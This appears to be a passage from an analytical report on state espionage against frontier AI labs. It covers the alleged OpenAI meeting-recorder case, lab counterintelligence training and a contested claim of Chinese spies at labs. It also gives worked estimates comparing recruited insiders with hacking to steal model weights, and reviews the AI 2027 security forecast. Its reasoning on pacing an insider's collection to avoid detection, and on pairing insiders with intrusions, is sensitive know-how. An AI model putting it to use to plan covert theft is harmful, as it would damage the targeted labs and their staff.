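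A hypothetical example shows why a patient intelligence service would limit what it asks for. Suppose the secret relationship alone carries a 1 percent monthly risk of exposure and each act of collection adds half a percentage point. A recruit who collects twice a month runs a 2 percent monthly risk and lasts 50 months on average, completing 100 acts. One who collects 18 times a month runs a 10 percent risk and lasts 10 months on average, completing 180, so collecting nine times as often yields less than twice as much in total.

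The patient recruit also sees four years of the lab's new work, while the hurried one sees less than a year. This helps the state a lot if it wants know-how or research direction, but much less if it wants a single set of weights.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan provides the most detailed public account of how a frontier lab found what it believed to be covert collection by an employee. He has pleaded not guilty, and the US government has not charged him as a foreign agent.

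Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the recorder was placed in an executive conference room around September 28, 2026, and OpenAI found it behind a television two days later. The company says it used AI to identify who had put it there. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint relies partly on questions Alfozan allegedly typed into a company tool about where executives and outside partners met. A camera installed in the room in early October allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on October 9, nine days after the recorder was found. He, his wife and another relative had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia.

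OpenAI reported no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, said the trip had been booked in advance, his client was not a flight risk, and people should not make assumptions about him because he is Saudi.

In November, prosecutors described a longer operation. They said Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. He had allegedly recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government, before a routine check found the device. He had also allegedly photographed a confidential document setting out the terms of a deal with another company. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated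 with the Saudi government* adds that some recordings went to an online storage account, and that he had transcripts generated by AI and sorted by date.

If that account is right, the collection lasted about three weeks, not two days. It would have produced the equivalent of four working weeks of audio, though an unattended recorder also picks up silence and small talk. The material prosecutors describe consists of plans and negotiations, which a listener can use without chips or engineers. Leaving a recorder was also riskier than attending meetings, because a security team could find it in a room he had no authority to use.

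The evidence about the Saudi government is harder to interpret. In an October filing, prosecutors said that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI initiative in the kingdom. According to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*, Alfozan replied in May that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. After the arrest, a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and infant son to fly home, the filing said. In November, prosecutors added that Alfozan had been in touch with the Saudi communications minister and had asked an OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the ministry.

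An intelligence source might have such contacts, but so might a prominent engineer with professional ties to both countries who was planning to take a job in one of them. Openly trying to hire someone is not espionage, and the minister had attended a roundtable that Alfozan hosted. Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

Prosecutors told the court in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On November 24, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them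 of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Engineers handle trade secrets in their work, so having such material does not prove he stole it. His trial is due to begin on January 20, although the defense plans to ask for a delay. He faces up to five years in prison.

One employee allegedly recorded a frontier lab's executives for weeks, until a routine check ended the recording. Nobody has yet established that a state was involved, so the case does not show what a state could do with a recruit.

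### What the labs tell their staff

OpenAI was warning employees about spies before the arrest. Mint reports that the company's training describes outsiders who offer money, listen in cafes or use romance to get close to someone, and that staff at Anthropic and Google have heard similar warnings. In one story, a foreign service sent a blond woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia, then a redheaded woman, then a young man. OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transit, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners or kitchen workers are compromised.

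Most of this advice protects against people outside the research teams and would not stop a researcher who had already agreed to help. But it could make recruiting him riskier for the service, because employees who recognize an approach are more likely to report it. If one in ten employees reports an approach, a service that approaches ten has about a 65 percent chance of being reported at least once (1 − 0.9^10). A service finds the rare willing employee by approaching many, so good training increases its risk of exposure.

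Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told the same reporters that companies traditionally verify who someone is and then trust them, which can miss threats that develop later. Nahum has a commercial interest in saying so, but PERSEREC's findings support this claim.

### Jacob Coxon's 90 percent

Coxon, the former lab researcher, told podcast host Patrick Bet-David that he was 90 percent sure Chinese spies were already inside OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said that the labs vet staff far less strictly than defense contractors do, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, and called for mandatory background checks and possibly restrictive hiring rules like those in aerospace. Paul Triolo replied that the claim seemed truly irresponsible, Antena 3 reports.

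The claim could be true even if very few employees were spies. If each of a company's 3,000 employees had a 1 in 1,300 chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one would be about 90 percent. That spy could be a product manager or a contractor with little access. Most of the Stasi's sources supplied almost nothing, so even if the claim is correct, it is weak evidence of how much is leaking.

Known espionage has been much rarer than that. The number of Americans now known to have been spying or trying to spy peaked at 35 in 1985, when the Defense Department had 4.3 million security clearances outstanding. That is roughly one for every 120,000 clearances, although some of the 35 had no clearance. At that rate, a company of 3,000 would have about a 2 percent chance of employing a spy. Coxon's figure implies a rate almost a hundred times higher.

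The rate may well be higher at the labs, because the 1985 count omits spies who were never identified and a few AI companies hold far more of what a rival state wants than the average military office did. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 serious operations a year, so it could aim several at each lab. It is much easier to believe that China has tried to recruit lab employees than that it has succeeded at two particular companies.

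The lack of arrests is weak evidence against a single spy but stronger evidence against a large network. At a 2 percent monthly risk of detection, a spy recruited two years ago would have a 62 percent chance of remaining undetected. For five spies, each in place for two years, the chance that none had been detected would be about 9 percent, though the companies or the FBI could have found some and said nothing. Randy Watt, whose firm conducts security assessments, told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He gave no basis for the number, and the one person caught has not been shown to be a spy.

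Coxon worked on training models, and nothing public suggests that he saw counterintelligence files. Better evidence would be a prosecution that proved a foreign service had directed an insider, a defector's records like those that exposed the Soviet program, or figures from the labs on how many insiders they have referred to the FBI. Unpublished methods appearing in a rival's model would also be evidence, although the rival could have obtained them through independent discovery, hacking or a lawful hire.

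The staff's nationality is not evidence for the claim. Even if one employee in 1,300 were a spy, almost everyone of any background would be innocent, and nobody could tell from that figure whether a particular colleague was one. Triolo's objection is easiest to defend on this ground. Coxon had no case to cite, and the suspicion falls on thousands of Chinese researchers. His estimate may still be right, but he has given nobody a way to check it.

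### What exposure costs the state

A state can have its diplomats expelled for recruiting an insider or for hacking. After the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, in 2001, the United States expelled about 50 Russian diplomats, and Moscow expelled as many Americans. Washington expelled 35 Russian officials in 2016, largely over election hacking, and 10 more in 2021, when it blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds intrusion and sanctioned Russian technology companies. In these cases the size of the response seems to have depended more on the damage and on relations between the two countries at the time than on the method.

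Theft of commercial secrets has usually brought milder penalties. Washington closed China's consulate in Houston in 2020, citing intellectual property theft, and Beijing closed an American consulate in reply. In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies, including Ding's own, over his theft, but did not sanction the Chinese government. Saudi Arabia faced no publicly known sanctions over its recruits at Twitter.

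Hacking and recruiting insiders differ most in the risk of criminal prosecution. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Recruits generally live within reach of American courts, and their handlers sometimes travel to countries where they can be arrested. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who sought jet engine secrets from GE Aviation, and extradited him to the United States. A judge there sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and he returned to China in a 2024 prisoner exchange.

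Not everyone gets caught. Two of the three men charged in the Twitter case were believed to be in Saudi Arabia when prosecutors announced the charges, according to Fox59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019). The third, Abouammo, was convicted of acting as a foreign agent, among other counts, and sentenced to three and a half years, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Government spies have received much longer sentences. In Herbig and Wiskoff's study, 41 percent of those who passed information and went to prison received initial sentences of 20 years or more. A few years in prison may not deter a company employee as much, although a frontier lab employee also has a great deal of income and stock to lose.

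An arrested recruit can also tell investigators who ran him, how they communicated and what the state's engineers kept asking about, whereas a hacker working from a government office in his own country cannot be questioned. An intrusion may expose servers and software that the state used against other targets, but the state can replace those more easily than a trusted person on a research team. Herbig suggests that theft over networks may make spies obsolete. The lower legal risk is one reason a state might prefer it.

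When one insider is caught, tighter security puts the state's other sources at greater risk. If an arrest led a lab to monitor its staff closely enough to double the monthly risk of exposure from 2 to 4 percent, the remaining recruits there would last an average of 25 months instead of 50. Discovering an intrusion can also make later hacking harder, but it gives colleagues less reason to suspect one another. A rival state that has lost its source might still gain a little if the new restrictions slow the lab's researchers.

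## A recruit and a cyber intrusion compared in a worked estimate

A recruit who passes on know-how helps his state build better models sooner, while hackers who steal weights give it a finished model to use. Counting both in months of catch-up makes them easier to compare. For know-how, the sum is

months gained = lead in months × share of the method the recruit knows × share that transfers

The first term, the lead, is how far the state's developers trail the lab. The second is the share of the lab's methods that the recruit knows, weighted by importance. If the lab is four months ahead and 1.2 of those months come from the recruit's own project, his share is 0.3, however many other projects the lab runs. The third is the share of what he knows that engineers at home can get working from his account. If they manage half, the state gains 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

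The four months come from Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The other two inputs are guesses that might fit a pretraining researcher at a lab with need-to-know rules, whose findings reach the engineers through a handler who does not understand them. A recruit who led research at a lab with no such rules, and could answer the engineers' follow-up questions, might rate 0.8 on both inputs, which would gain his state about 2.6 months.

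| Lead | Cautious inputs (0.3 and 0.5) | Generous inputs (0.8 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 0.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 9 months | 1.4 months | 5.8 months |
| 12 months | 1.8 months | 7.7 months |

The gain grows in proportion to the lead. The lead could be nine months even when released models look four months apart, if the lab has not released its best model.

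All these figures are probably too high. Part of any lead comes from chips, which a recruit can't deliver. If chips account for half of it, his contribution halves. If the state would have learned half of the rest anyway through hacking, hiring or published papers, it halves again. With a four-month lead, the cautious recruit would then be worth less than five days and the generous one less than three weeks.

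### Stolen weights age, and a recruit keeps reporting

When hackers steal a lab's best weights, they immediately close the whole lead for anyone who only wants to use the model. Two months later, the state's own developers are two months behind the stolen model, and after four months they have matched it. The model may still be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the theft no longer helps with ordinary work.

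A single report from a recruit loses value in the same way, because the state's developers would have found the method themselves within about four months. He can supply new reports if he stays, but their gains don't accumulate. In the cautious case, a recruit who reports for a year keeps his state 3.4 months behind instead of four while he keeps reporting. He does not bring it 12 × 0.6 months closer.

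One way to compare the two is to multiply the months gained by the number of months the gain lasts. The stolen model's advantage starts at four months and falls steadily to zero over four months, so it scores 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8. The recruit scores 0.6 per month of reporting, so he needs a little over 13 months to match the theft, or about three months with the generous inputs.

The table uses two lengths of service discussed earlier: 10 months for a recruit with a 10 percent monthly risk of exposure, and 50 months for one with a 2 percent monthly risk.

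| Lead | One theft of weights | Cautious recruit, 10 months | Cautious recruit, 50 months | Generous recruit, 10 months | Generous recruit, 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 6 | 30 | 26 | 128 |
| 9 months | 41 | 14 | 68 | 58 | 288 |

Hackers can also return. If they stole a new model every four months, they would score 24 a year, compared with about 7 for the recruit on the cautious estimate and 31 on the generous one. A longer lead favors the hackers because a stolen model then starts further ahead and also takes longer to become obsolete. Their score therefore rises with the square of the lead, while the recruit's rises in proportion to it.

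The scores weight a month of better use and a month of faster building equally, though a state may value them differently. The calculation also assumes that the state has enough chips to run the stolen model as widely as it likes, and that the recruit keeps the same access for years. The second assumption is doubtful because these companies change so quickly.

### Four cases side by side

The entries below are judgments. They assume a lab with ordinary industry security and a state with capable AI engineers.

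| Case | What the state obtains | Speed | Durability | Cost | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Methods in his own area, failed experiments and plans; rarely weights | Answers within days or weeks, but better models only after the next training run | Lasts as long as he keeps his job and access | Modest payments and a handler, after a possibly long search for someone willing | Low each month if he only talks, but it adds up over years |
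| Infrastructure engineer | Code and designs of computing systems; sometimes weights, or help in reaching them | Weeks to months; weights are useful at once | Weights age within months, while code lasts until the lab replaces it | Similar to the researcher | Higher, because copying leaves records |
| Intrusion alone | Whatever employees have written down; weights if hackers reach them | Possibly months to get in, then a great deal at once | Weights age, but hackers who stay unnoticed can keep collecting | Up to $10 million for a state's standard operation on RAND's scale | Uncertain, and the hackers themselves rarely face arrest |
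| Recruit and intrusion together | Documents and possibly weights, along with someone who can explain them | Probably faster than intrusion alone | The longest, if both remain in place | Both sets of costs | Two ways to be discovered, and either could expose the other |

Money matters less than the table may suggest. For a developer that spends $500 million a year, 0.6 months of progress is worth about $25 million and 2.6 months more than $100 million, so even a $10 million operation could pay for itself. RAND adds that states reuse their hacking tools, so each further operation costs much less than building the tools did. For recruitment, the scarce resource is a willing person with the right job.

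The closest public example of the engineer is Linwei Ding, although the evidence does not show that he was working for a state when he copied Google's files. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, a later indictment alleged that he took more than 1,000 unique files, about twice as many as in the first charges.

The evidence on how long an intrusion stays hidden is mixed. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled groups that stay inside a network, go undiscovered for years. A theft of weights should be easier to notice because the file is so large, but ten participants in a January 2025 polling session on AI security gave the US government only a 47 percent chance of finding out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027.

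### When a recruit works with hackers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real attack campaign will typically combine several methods from different categories, one after another or at the same time. According to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), US intelligence warned in November 2026 that China was using both "honey traps" and hacking to get AI and chip technology.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, China has spies in every leading American company. They tell Beijing what a new model can do, and Beijing sends its hackers to steal the weights. The spies' job in the story is plausible. They help the state decide which model is worth a major operation, without taking anything out of the companies themselves.

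A recruit can also make stolen documents more useful. Suppose hackers copy documents and code that cover 0.8 of a lab's methods, but engineers at home can get only 0.4 of that working because they have nobody to ask. With a four-month lead, the state gains 4 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 months. If a recruit answers the engineers' questions and raises the 0.4 to 0.7, the gain is 2.2 months. That adds almost a month, compared with the 0.6 months he would have delivered alone. He adds nothing if the documents already contain everything he knows and his answers don't help the engineers.

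These inputs are also guesses, but they show where the disagreement with skeptics of recruitment lies. Once hackers can read the lab's files, a recruit's value depends almost entirely on how well he can explain those files through a handler.

Working with hackers also puts the recruit at risk. In the cautious case, a researcher would score 30 over his remaining 50 months, so a state that lost him by using him in one theft scoring 8 would be worse off. An infrastructure engineer who knows only a tenth of the methods would score 10 over the same period, about as much as the theft. A state with both kinds of recruit therefore has more reason to risk the engineer, and a lab that catches someone helping hackers may have other recruits on its staff.

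### The AI 2027 Security Forecast

Few people have tried to put numbers on theft from AI labs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to, but as an example of work that does, they cite a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. That supplement, Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), estimates how well a fictional leading American company called OpenBrain would protect itself through 2027, and how many of its employees would be leaking to China.

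Dean splits RAND's five security levels into two scales. To reach a given level for weights, a company needs a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of matching capacity from stealing its frontier model within two months. To reach a level for secrets, it needs the same chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most important kilobytes of information from the past month. A kilobyte is about 170 words, which a person can say in little more than a minute. Dean writes that stealing secrets requires about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month imply 2 billion times less.

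| OpenBrain | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Employees with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised employees | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Employees count as having privileged access if they may see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. They count as compromised if they are leaking it, as spies or under pressure. Dean starts by assuming that 0.5 percent of employees with privileged access are compromised, which he says roughly matches the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. He doubles the rate by 2026 because he expects China to try harder. In his estimate, the company cuts access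 sharply in 2027 as AI takes over much of the research, and the last spy loses privileged access.

In the scenario, China trails by about six months until early 2027, when it steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model.

Dean does not convert leaked secrets into months, but the catch-up formula gives an estimate. A compromised employee who knows a tenth of the method, half of which transfers, would be worth 6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3 months. If twenty such employees each knew a random tenth, together they would know 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, of the method, and China would gain about 2.6 months. Yet the scenario has China six months behind. Perhaps that gap already accounts for the leaks, in which case China would have trailed by almost 11 months without them. Otherwise, Dean must think most of the secrets would have been of little use.

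The scenario also suggests how stolen weights could speed up development. Dean expects AI to double OpenBrain's research speed by December 2026 and to make its Chinese rival's research 50 percent faster. A stolen model would then speed up the rival's research by another third. If that benefit faded over four months, the rival would gain about 0.7 months of progress, close to the 0.6 months from the cautious recruit. This estimate holds only if AI doubles labs' research speed, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that this speedup was behind schedule.

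Dean took some of his assumptions from very small polls. In the January 2025 session, participants gave, on average, a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers on a US government AI project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after selection to prevent it. That is about 1 in 280 for each researcher. Dean's rate for 2026 is 1 in 100. It makes sense that a private company with lighter vetting would have a higher rate, but nobody has measured how much higher. Jacob Coxon's claim requires a rate of only about 1 employee in 1,300.

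In an earlier poll at a Berkeley workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents thought a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend AI security workshops may worry about theft more than most.

### How the forecast has held up

Nobody outside the labs can check Dean's most important number, the count of compromised employees. The lack of public cases makes it look high. His table implies about 250 months of combined service by compromised employees between December 2024 and late 2026. At a 2 percent monthly risk of discovery, the chance that none was discovered would be below 1 percent. But a company might dismiss a leaker quietly, so the lack of public cases doesn't refute the figure.

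Dean's security levels are more plausible. For 2025 and 2026, he put the leading company at the second level for secrets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have that level's measures in place. The third level for weights, which Dean expected by the end of 2026, is harder to confirm. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its discussions worried that many labs still had security closer to that of universities or startups, which left them open to insiders as well as hackers.

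The assumed six-month lag has also held up fairly well, since it falls within the range that researchers have measured for released models.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario on quantitative measures. If the scenario's theft of weights were delayed to match, it would happen around early 2028, although a spy service has no reason to time a theft by AI benchmarks. The group also found that the leading American labs were zero to two months apart, much closer than in AI 2027, which had the others three to nine months behind the leader. A state can therefore get nearly the same know-how by recruiting at whichever leading lab has the weakest security.

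AI hacking ability advanced faster than the scenario predicted. *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality*, an independent project, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions and rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track. It found that most of the predicted capabilities arrived late, while several of the predicted security developments came early. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before the scenario expected such a model. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had considered the scenario far-fetched in 2025, wrote a year later that many of its predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

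Better AI hacking tools could make intrusion cheaper relative to recruiting, since software that finds flaws doesn't need a willing employee. The same tools also help labs find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and the tracker's examples don't show whether attackers or labs gain more.

Dean's forecast has no separate estimate for distillation. This gap looks larger now than it did in April 2025, given the scale of copying alleged since then.

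### Which inputs drive the result

The formulas are simple multiplication, so an input matters as much as it might plausibly vary.

| Input | Plausible range | Effect on a recruit's score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 3 to 9 months | 3-fold | Measured on released models, then adjusted |
| Share of the method he knows | 0.3 to 0.8 | 2.7-fold | A guess from how labs organize access |
| Share that transfers | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.6-fold | A guess; studies of other technologies suggest large losses |
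| Length of service | 10 to 50 months | 5-fold | Careers of known American spies, mostly in government |
| Share that other channels would supply anyway | None to half | 2-fold | A guess |

Across these ranges, a recruit's score varies by a factor of 128. Length of service has the widest range, so the score depends most on how long he avoids discovery. The share that transfers could easily be lower than 0.5, particularly for the engineering knowledge that labs find hardest to write down.

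The score for a theft of weights depends on fewer things, but it still varies 9-fold as the lead goes from three months to nine. It must also be multiplied by the chance that the theft succeeds, which can't be estimated from public information. If hackers have a 20 percent chance, a theft that scores 8 when it succeeds averages only 1.6. A cautious recruit would match that in under three months. A state that seeks a recruit may also fail, and the Stasi's register suggests that many of its recruits would have delivered almost nothing.

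So the estimate cannot rank the two methods, but it does show when each does better. Stealing weights does better when the lead is long, the model is poorly guarded and chips are plentiful. The recruit does better when the lead is short, provided he stays in place for a year or more and the engineers who receive his reports can ask him questions.

A lab could do this calculation better than any outsider. It knows which employees work on which projects and roughly how much each project improved its latest model, so it could replace the guess about what one person knows with a figure for every role. It would still have to guess how much a foreign team could do with the information.
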